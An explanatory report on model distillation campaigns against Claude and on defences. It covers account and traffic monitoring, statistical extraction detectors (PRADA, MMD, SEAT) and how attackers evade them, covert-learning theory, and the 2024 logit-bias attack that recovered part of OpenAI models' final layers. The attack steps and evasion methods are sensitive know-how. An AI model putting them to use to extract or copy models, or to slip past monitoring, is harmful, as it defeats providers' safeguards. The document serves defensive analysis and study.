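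The first of the three measures the agencies recommend is to look for suspicious accounts, networks and prompts. A provider should compare what an account pays with how much it uses, and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or send as much traffic as a large company. These checks would flag programmers sharing one person's subscription, but also an honest firm that moves a finished product to a new supplier and runs at full volume from the first day.

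The second measure is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a provider might reduce the depth of the reasoning, use a different but correct line of argument, or vary the style, all without telling the customer. Secrecy keeps the distiller from noticing and changing accounts, but an honest customer flagged by mistake also gets worse service and doesn't know to complain. SecureWorld points out that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them.

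The third is to share information, so that developers, cloud companies and aggregators can connect traffic that each sees only in part. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has written that the government plans to tell US companies about attempts at unauthorised distillation. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who would organise the exchange between competing companies or what legal protection they would have.

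### What the logs miss

Resellers and aggregators can remove the metadata that Anthropic used to identify DeepSeek's researchers and Moonshot's senior staff. If an aggregator replaces each customer's network address and software details with its own, the provider can't use those details to distinguish a lab's requests from those of the aggregator's other customers. The provider still sees the requests' times, volume and content, along with the aggregator's own account details. Now that Anthropic has publicly described its methods, a careful lab also has good reason to remove identifying details from its requests before sending them.

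Anthropic says the proxy networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When a customer uses a cloud platform, the cloud company takes the payment, so it holds the records that would show several accounts paying with the same card. How much of that information it shares with the model developer depends on their contract.

If a contract forbids the provider from storing prompts, an analyst who discovers a campaign's standard prompt in June cannot search April's traffic for it and must rely on whatever billing and usage records remain.

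Detecting a distillation network may interrupt it only briefly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace a suspicious network to the organisation behind it and act against everything that organisation uses, instead of banning accounts one by one.

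The February 2026 bans do not appear to have driven the labs away. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the minimum it had reported in February, and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the labs had also begun to forward their own customers' requests to Claude. Uren (2026) had already taken a pessimistic view in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

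Forwarded requests are particularly hard to recognise by their content. They come from real people with ordinary questions, who believe they are using Kimi or a DeepSeek model, so they need not show the repetition of an artificial set of prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot showed Claude's answers to its customers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. (Anthropic's newer defences concentrate on the hidden reasoning that such schemes try to recover.)

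A lab can also avoid querying the model by buying other people's conversations with it. SenseTime, another of the seven labs, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges. Those exchanges appear in the provider's log as normal activity, because the users simply wanted answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also notes that blocking is difficult when the users were legitimate. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations.

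### The privacy cost of logging

Better detection requires a provider to record more about its customers and keep it for longer. An account opened in March and another opened in June may share a card, but the provider can't see this if it deletes payment records after 30 days. It can store some data in a less revealing form, for example by running each card number through a secret formula that always gives the same code for the same card, then keeping only the codes to compare. Prompts are harder to store this way, because analysts often need to read the text to tell a student's homework from a lab's training data.

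Anthropic's September report describes sensitive data in requests that other AI labs forwarded to Claude. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, believing that Kimi would analyse it. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. The labs probably exposed this information without their customers' knowledge. Those customers had no agreement with Anthropic, which ended up holding their data and describing some of it publicly.

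Matching metadata with the public profiles of a company's staff raises a similar concern, because the technique that identified people at Moonshot could also identify a journalist or dissident who opened an account under another name. Providers can reduce this risk by limiting who may search the logs and for what purpose, and by sharing only technical indicators, not whole conversations, with other companies. Such limits slow investigations somewhat, but the delay seems justified for a provider with customers in many countries.

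### Denials and doubts

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations groundless and stigmatising and urged Washington to stop, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that China also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's letter. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

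Many critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Just Security replies that the labs distilling Claude used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access controls, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. Whichever side is right, Anthropic's past conduct doesn't affect whether the accounts were linked, for example by a shared payment card.

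Anthropic's interests affect how far outsiders should trust its reading of the evidence. It competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and it used the campaigns to argue for them in its February disclosure. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published only totals, descriptions and an approximation of one prompt. Outsiders can't use these to check how it linked the accounts or how many honest customers its methods would have caught.

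OpenAI's letter offers some corroboration because OpenAI observed its own platform, though it too competes with the accused. The agencies' advisory is not fully independent of the companies' claims. According to SecureWorld's summary, it repeats Anthropic's February report of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and cites the industry's own disclosures about proxy networks. It adds details about other developers' models, but some of its dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

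An independent auditor could settle much of this by examining the logs under a confidentiality agreement, an arrangement Toner describes as a way to verify other sensitive information about AI development. The auditor could check whether the accounts match as Anthropic says. They could also apply the same rule for linking accounts to a sample of customers known to be honest, and count how many it wrongly includes.

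The logs would still provide little evidence of how much the labs gained from their training. SenseTime is one partial exception, because it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which left traces of the training in Anthropic's records. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner, testifying five months earlier, said that its importance was unclear from public information and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The number of exchanges can't be used to determine which view is right, because a lab may discard most of what it collects.

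## Statistical tests for extraction queries, from PRADA to traffic windows

Anthropic's analysts recognised some distillation traffic by what the prompts asked for. But nobody can read millions of prompts, and a careful thief would avoid distinctive requests. A statistical test can check many queries at once and raise an alarm if they differ as a group from what honest customers send.

### PRADA and the spacing of synthetic images

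*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early test of this kind for image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a class, such as the digit it shows. The paper assumed that the thief had only a few real pictures, perhaps ten per class, and had to make the rest.

A thief in that position takes a picture he has already sent and alters it slightly, in the way most likely to change the model's answer. One well-known attack changes the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, a tenth of the full range. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test dataset, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel can change by that amount, the new picture is at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one. Hundreds of synthetic pictures therefore lie at almost the same distance from an earlier one. The distances between an honest customer's pictures vary more and roughly follow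 a normal distribution.

PRADA checks each client's distances against that curve. For every new picture, it finds the closest earlier one that the model put in the same class and records the distance. To save memory, it keeps only some of the earlier pictures. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the distances fit a normal distribution badly. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold, which the provider chooses by running the test on honest traffic.

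On MNIST, PRADA detected the attack described above after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic, and raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients. It needed more than 5,000 queries to detect an attack that began with random pictures. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it missed an attack that made larger changes to each picture, unless the researchers set a stricter threshold. But with that threshold, it often flagged a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly while driving towards it.

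Juuti and colleagues estimated that a thief could evade their own test by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself needed, which would hide the suspicious spacing. The thief could also split the queries among several accounts, because PRADA examines one client at a time. *ES Attack* (2020) later evaded PRADA without dummy queries. Its method generated images from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 produced for MNIST. The paper also describes PRADA as too slow for a commercial service.

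Someone copying a language model rarely needs synthetic inputs. They can use real questions from exam collections, forums or encyclopaedia articles, and these lack the artificial spacing that PRADA detects.

### Comparing a window of queries with honest traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) presents a detector that instead compares the mix of subjects and styles in a batch of queries with the mix in the provider's usual traffic. Real questions chosen for extraction may each look normal, but a large batch of them will probably have a different mix. The detector judges each batch, called a traffic window, as a whole. The queries in a window may come from one account, a group of accounts, or everyone who used the service in a short period.

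The detector first uses a small, ready-made language model to convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Two questions about insurance get similar lists, while a question about chemistry gets a different one.

It then needs a measure of how similar two embeddings *x* and *y* are. The usual choice is

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. Liu, Guo and Dong average the results for four values of σ, so that the test doesn't depend on one choice.

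To compare a batch *X* of *m* honest queries with an incoming window *Y* of *n* queries, the detector computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(x_i, y_j).

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each query with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within the honest batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the batch and the window come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal, say 0.50, and the result is about 0.50 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0. If a thief's window consists of medical questions, they might resemble each other more, with an average of 0.60, and resemble the honest queries less, with an average of 0.45. The result is then 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.20.

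The detector compares the window with 20 honest batches and averages the results, because any one batch may be unusual. It flags the window if the average exceeds a threshold.

The provider doesn't need examples of extraction to set the threshold, which is useful because it doesn't know how the next attacker will choose queries. It draws two batches from past honest traffic, computes the MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of those values.

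Under that rule, the detector would wrongly flag roughly 5% of honest windows if it compared each incoming window with only one batch. Liu, Guo and Dong measured 5.3% in that set-up. Averaging comparisons with several batches lowers the rate, because an average varies less than a single comparison and so exceeds the threshold less often. With five batches, the rate had already dropped to 0.3%.

### Detection rates at different shares of extraction

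Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, with one set of extraction queries and one set of normal queries in each pair. The extraction queries came from four published attacks and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text taken from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news items and real users' medical questions to a chatbot. For each pair, they set aside a fifth of the normal queries to measure false alarms. They then built windows of 1,500 queries with different shares of extraction traffic, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

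The detector flagged 0.3% of the honest windows. It flagged 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries were for extraction, 93.7% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more.

The steep drop below 10% follows from the formula. If a share ρ of a window is extraction traffic and the rest is honest, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of pure extraction, so the signal is a hundredth of its full strength at 10% and a four-hundredth at 5%. Larger windows help because the random variation between honest windows is roughly inversely proportional to their size. On five of the pairs, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. But if a thief halves his share of the traffic, the provider needs windows about four times as large to detect him as reliably. Detecting a 1% share as reliably as the detector now finds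 10% would take windows of about 150,000 queries, and honest traffic would have to be stable enough for such a small change to stand out.

The average was 59.0%, but the detection rate also varied widely between pairs. A thief whose queries resemble those of the provider's customers is much harder to detect. At a 5% share, the detector flagged every window that mixed the thief's Wikipedia text with film reviews, but only 4% of those that mixed Wikipedia text with reading-comprehension questions, which are also based on Wikipedia. At 10%, it flagged more than 99% of windows for 12 of the 14 pairs, but only 61% and 51% for the other two.

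The 0.3% false positive rate is uncertain because it represents only about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows. Many of those windows must also have shared queries, since the fifty windows of film reviews contain 75,000 reviews, while the dataset has only 50,000 and the researchers had set aside a fifth of it. More importantly, the honest traffic in each pair usually came from one dataset, collected for one purpose. Customers of a commercial API ask about many subjects, and their interests change when, for example, school exams begin or a popular new application starts using the model. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that such changes can make the reference traffic and threshold out of date.

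### PRADA and SEAT on text queries

Liu, Guo and Dong also adapted six older methods to the same embeddings, windows and honest reference traffic. One was SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021), which counts pairs of very similar queries from one account, on the assumption that a thief often sends variations of the same input. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes SEAT's similarity detector as an encoder made more robust by adversarial training, which is training on inputs designed to fool it. In its original tests on images, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and thieves who knew about it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

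The table shows the percentage of windows each method flagged. The Mahalanobis method measures the average distance of queries from the centre of honest traffic, adjusted for that traffic's normal spread.

| Method | Honest windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | 50% extraction | Only extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
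| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

The Mahalanobis method detects more windows than MMD when extraction queries make up 5% of the traffic, but it also flags one honest window in seven. SEAT and PRADA are worse than MMD on every measure, except that SEAT, like MMD, detects all the windows of pure extraction.

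PRADA's results are also erratic. For one pair of query sets, it flagged 69% of windows when a quarter of the queries were for extraction, none when half were, and all when every query was. The adapted version raises an alarm if the score is unusually high or unusually low. As the share of extraction queries grew, the score probably moved from one extreme to the other, passing through the normal range. The fit of distances to a bell curve is therefore a poor measure of how much extraction a window of text queries contains.

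PRADA and SEAT were designed for images. When applied to text, PRADA's original procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of thieves' streams, so it was slightly more likely to flag an honest user. SEAT's original procedure flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of thieves' accounts. These results show that the methods don't carry over to text, without contradicting the original image results.

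Liu, Guo and Dong adapted the competing methods themselves, and methods with different false alarm rates are hard to rank fairly. Independent comparisons, such as the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, are a useful check.

### Thieves who adapt, and thieves already in the reference traffic

A thief who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like honest traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong simulated this against a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one version, the thief penalised queries that increased the MMD when choosing which to send. In the other, the thief chose the queries closest to the region that the detector accepts as normal.

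At a 5% share of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with the first version and 78% with the second. At 10% and above, the detector still flagged every window. The accuracy of the thief's student model also fell, from 76.4% to about 67% in both versions, on a task where guessing would give about 50%.

This is encouraging for the provider, but the experiment covers only one attack on one small task. The simulated thief could only choose among existing queries. Liu, Guo and Dong note that a stronger thief might paraphrase useful questions in the style of honest customers, and so keep more of the questions' value.

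The detector can also fail if a thief was already active when the provider collected its reference traffic. The researchers tested this by adding extraction queries to the supposedly honest reference traffic. The table gives the percentage of windows flagged. It uses only one random seed, so its first row differs slightly from the main results.

| Extraction in the reference pool | Honest windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction |
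|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

As before, the signal depends on the squared difference between the share of extraction queries in the window and their share in the reference pool, which explains these numbers. If the pool contains 5% extraction queries, a window with 5% looks normal. An honest window and a window with 10% both differ from that pool by five percentage points, and the detector flags them at similar rates, 62.7% and 57.4%. With a clean pool, it flags windows with 5% at almost the same rate, 59.7%.

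Contamination is a realistic danger, because the US agencies say American models have been distilled since at least late 2024. A provider could build its first reference pool from the traffic of customers it has vetted, and check new traffic before adding it. But if vetted customers ask about different subjects from everyone else, the detector will flag honest newcomers.

### Thirty false alarms for nine real ones

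Extraction is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a provider examines 10,000 windows (15 million queries) a day, and extraction makes up 10% of the traffic in ten of those windows. The detector will flag about nine of the ten (10 × 0.937). It will also flag about 30 of the 9,990 windows without extraction (9,990 × 0.003), so fewer than a quarter of the day's roughly 39 alarms will be real.

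With SEAT's rates from the same comparison, the provider would get about 1,360 false alarms and six real ones. Making the MMD detector more sensitive also makes it less useful. On five of the pairs, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%, which would mean about 160 false alarms a day.

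A team of analysts could investigate 39 windows a day. Blocking them automatically would be much harder to justify, because the 30 false alarms alone would affect 45,000 honest queries. Even in the nine windows that contain extraction, nine out of ten queries are honest, and the detector does not identify which queries are extraction. Analysts can use an alarm to narrow their search, but they still have to find the accounts responsible.

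The test is fairly quick to run. In the researchers' timing experiment it took about 1.3 seconds per window, including the time to compute the embeddings, so 10,000 windows would take less than four hours. The greater drawback is that the test needs access to customers' text. A provider that has promised not to store prompts could compute the embeddings as queries arrive, but analysts would have little to read after an alarm.

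### Accounts too small to fill a window

The February 2026 campaigns against Claude involved 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. The standard test needs a window of 1,500 queries, so if the provider tested each account separately, the average account would never send enough. The 1,000 queries in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark would not fill a window either.

The provider could use smaller windows. On the five pairs where the researchers varied the window size, the detector flagged nearly all windows of pure extraction traffic even at 100 queries per window. But at that size it flagged only 4.8% of windows in which extraction made up a tenth of the traffic. A thief could therefore hide by sending nine ordinary queries with each extraction query, although he would have to pay for the extra queries.

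Testing accounts separately might also flag honest specialists. Almost all of the insurance firm's queries are about insurance, so they differ from the provider's general traffic as much as a thief's medical questions do, and the detector might flag the firm every day. Liu, Guo and Dong's experiments do not measure this problem, because their honest windows always came from the same dataset as the reference traffic. The provider could instead compare the firm with its own past queries, but a new customer has none, and if a thief extracted from the first day, his extraction queries would look normal.

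When a campaign is spread over thousands of accounts, the provider has to pool their queries. If it pools all traffic, the thief's share may be too small to detect. If the 16 million exchanges had been part of a billion, they would have made up 1.6% of the traffic. Pooling only accounts that share a payment card or some other link keeps the thief's share higher, and three average accounts from the February campaigns would be enough to fill a window. The statistical test is therefore most useful after an analyst has linked the accounts, to check whether the group's queries look like those of ordinary customers.

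### Queries that reveal nothing to an observer

Better statistics might improve these results, but cryptographers have shown that for some models no practical test of the queries can work. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) asks whether someone can learn an unknown function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing. One example is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to run experiments but doesn't want it to discover what the results mean. A thief querying a model while the provider monitors the queries is in a similar position.

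For example, a model might take four bits and return one, the sum of the first and third, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. A thief who doesn't know this rule wants to find out whether the first bit matters. He needs the answer to 1000, but sending that query would reveal what he is testing.

He instead sends two random inputs, 0110 and 1101, and the model returns 1 for both. He adds the inputs bit by bit to get a mask, 1011, then adds the mask to 1000 to get 0011. He sends 0011, and the model returns 1. Because the model only adds bits, this output equals the sum of its outputs for 1000 and the two random inputs. The outputs for the random inputs cancel out (1 + 1 = 0), so the output for 1000 must be 1, which means the first bit does matter. The provider has seen only the queries 0110, 1101 and 0011.

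With four bits, the provider could try every possible mask. Canetti and Karchmer's method uses much longer inputs and also flips a few bits of each masked query at random, so the provider can't remove the mask with ordinary algebra. The flipped bits occasionally give the thief a wrong answer, but he can correct for this by combining many answers.

The method's secrecy depends on the difficulty of a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. The task is to work out which bits a function adds up, given random examples, some with wrong answers. Cryptographers generally assume, but have not proved, that no fast solution exists. If they are right, no efficient program can distinguish the masked queries from random ones. Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees of moderate size, a type of model that companies sell access to. They name PRADA among the defences that a thief using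 the method could get past.

Karchmer (2022) turned this into a general result about "observational" defences, which try to detect extraction from the statistical pattern of a client's queries. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches thieves before they can copy the model. Assuming that Learning Parity with Noise is hard enough, no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. Masked queries look like random inputs, so a defence that lets honest clients send random inputs must also let the thief's queries through.

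*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies a thief who splits his queries among several servers whose operators do not all share their records. This attack needs no unproven assumption about hard problems, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of servers. A model sold through several cloud companies with separate logs could, in principle, give a thief a similar opportunity.

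These proofs don't extend to language models. They concern functions of bit strings with a simple mathematical structure, which lets the thief mask a query by adding inputs together and predicting how the answers will combine. Nobody knows how to do this with text, for example by adding a random sentence to a question about tax law and then subtracting the sentence's answer from the reply. Honest customers of a language model also don't send random strings, so queries that looked random would be easy to detect. The results show that monitoring queries can't be guaranteed to protect every kind of model, but they don't show that it must fail for language models.

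A thief who wants to copy a language model can avoid the test more simply by asking ordinary questions, because a student model can learn a great deal from the answers. Covert learning matters only where random examples are not enough to learn from. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude were ordinary questions. If such requests have the same mix of subjects, languages and styles as the provider's honest traffic, the expected MMD² is zero, and larger windows won't help detect them.

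A thief who wants only one ability has to send many extra queries to match the mix of ordinary traffic. If 2% of ordinary questions are about mathematics, he has to send 50,000 queries to collect 1,000 mathematical answers. A thief who wants a general assistant can use nearly all the answers, so he needs few extra queries.

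## How token scores gave away a layer of OpenAI's models

A provider can also protect a model by returning less information with each answer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token scores from OpenAI's API to copy the final layer of two commercial language models. Unlike distillation, the attack recovers actual parameters, though only a small share of them. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, which made the attack much more expensive.

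### A toy model with five tokens

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the final layer, to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The length of the hidden state, called the hidden width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

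The table shows an invented model with five tokens and a hidden width of two. The model computes the logit for "red" on prompt A as 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3.

| Token | Row of the final layer | Prompt A, hidden state (2, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden state (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| red | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
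| blue | (−1, 3) | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose a thief can see the logits but not the hidden states or the matrix. He notices that each logit for prompt C is the sum of the logits for A and B. The logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of those two sets, such as twice B minus A, because any two-number hidden state can be made from (2, 1) and (1, 3). Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the thief knows the hidden width is two.

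The logits for *n* prompts form a matrix Q = W × H, where W is the final layer and H contains the *n* hidden states. The rank of Q (its number of linearly independent columns) can't exceed the hidden width, and with enough varied prompts the two are normally equal.

The thief can also recover the final layer, except for an unknown two-by-two matrix that multiplies it. He places the logits for A and B side by side to form a matrix with five rows and two columns, which equals the real final layer times the unknown matrix. He can't remove this unknown factor, because a model with the five-by-two matrix as its final layer and suitably adjusted hidden states would produce exactly the same logits.

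Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. They tested this on six open models, and in five of them their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision.

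### From five visible scores to all of them

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, rather than logits, and only for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the serving layer adds to a chosen token's logit to make the model more or less likely to pick it. A customer could use this bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and correct for the bias. Repeating this with other tokens covered the whole vocabulary.

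Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the customer learned only the differences between logits, but these were enough for the attack. At four new scores per query, one full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden width takes fewer queries per list, because the thief needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

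Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but Carlini and colleagues attacked only five OpenAI models, for which they had received permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
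| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage. After adjusting for the unknown factor, they found that their copies typically differed from the real weights by 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, a matrix of random starting weights was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models. They then deleted the data.

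### Separating the bias from the scores

The team told the affected providers about the attack in December 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. According to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI's API now returns log-probabilities from before it applies the bias, according to the technical note *llm api probs*. Customers can still use a bias to change which token the model picks, but no longer to bring hidden scores into the top five. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

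After these changes, the attack was still possible but needed more queries. A thief can gradually raise the bias on a token until the model picks it. If that takes a bias of 4, the token's logit was 4 below the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned biased log-probabilities. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, that means about 1.5 billion queries instead of 100 million. That many one-token requests with constantly changing biases should also be easy to spot in an access log.

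Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They point out that a thief pays most of the cost only once. In the toy model, a thief who already has the lists for A and B might learn that a new prompt gives "yes" a logit of 0 and "no" a logit of 5. The only combination of the two lists that fits is twice B minus A, so the other three logits must be 5, −5 and 15. In the larger example, about 4,096 scores would give him all 100,000. He could also publish the first lists so others would not have to pay for them.

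Both groups think that removing the logit bias entirely would be an effective defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one common use of the feature. They also consider limiting how many biased queries a customer can send about one prompt, but a thief could get round this, like any other per-customer limit, by using many accounts. Storing the model's weights less precisely, as many providers do to save memory, did not help. The attack worked equally well on a Llama model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

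A more thorough solution is to design the final layer so that the logits no longer lie in such a narrow space. Finlayson and colleagues consider this the most expensive option because the provider has to train a new model.

### The cost to developers

The combination of features that OpenAI restricted had ordinary uses. Suppose the insurance firm asks a model to sort claims into categories A to E and wants to know how likely each category is. Before March 2024, it could give all five letters a bias of 100 and receive their log-probabilities. Afterwards, some letters might be missing because the model gave other words higher probabilities. A developer who had used the bias this way asked for a workaround in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

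Users in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that at about the same time the API had begun to return up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five. The firm would therefore probably still see all five letters if it prompted the model to reply with a single letter. It could not do this if OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities altogether. In *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, a developer who needed log-probabilities to process a model's results complained that his product was useless on a newer interface that did not yet return them.

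OpenAI's compromise therefore seems reasonable. It stopped the cheapest version of the attack, and developers kept both features, losing only the ability to see their combined effect. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft continued to expand access to the scores, adding log-probabilities for chat models to a general release of its API dated June 2024, three months after OpenAI's change.

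### Recognising a model by its scores

Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers benefit from being able to recover full lists of scores. Two models with different final layers produce logits in different spaces, so a full list can identify the model that produced it. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many stages of training. A list from one copy fitted that copy's space but not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

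A customer could use the space in which a model's logits lie to find out whether the provider has quietly changed the model. If the logits for a prompt change but still lie in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes, the final layer has changed too. An auditor could also check whether a company is selling somebody else's open model under its own name, against the terms of its licence. But the company could avoid a match by training the model a little further.

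This signature can identify copied weights, but it is of little use against distillation. A student model has its own final layer, so its logits lie in a different space from the teacher's even if it has learned to give similar answers.

An attacker can also use full scores to estimate a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and saw the drop in variation between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the real width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty lists would make the estimate too high. From that guess, they estimated that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI has not published the width.

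### Log-probabilities and new attacks in 2025 and 2026

Some newer models have continued to return log-probabilities. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, obtained them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, all released by spring 2025. With 20 values from a single request, they could tell which number format a model used for its logits. They searched for a constant that, added to all 20 values, gave numbers the format can store exactly. The method reveals this small engineering detail but not the model's weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had used a 32-bit one.

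The top scores can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the top logits can disclose details of an image unrelated to the question.

The slower attack also remained possible on some services. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's API still let customers set a logit bias while seeing the log-probability of the most likely token. A customer could therefore find any other token's score by searching for the bias that made the model pick it.

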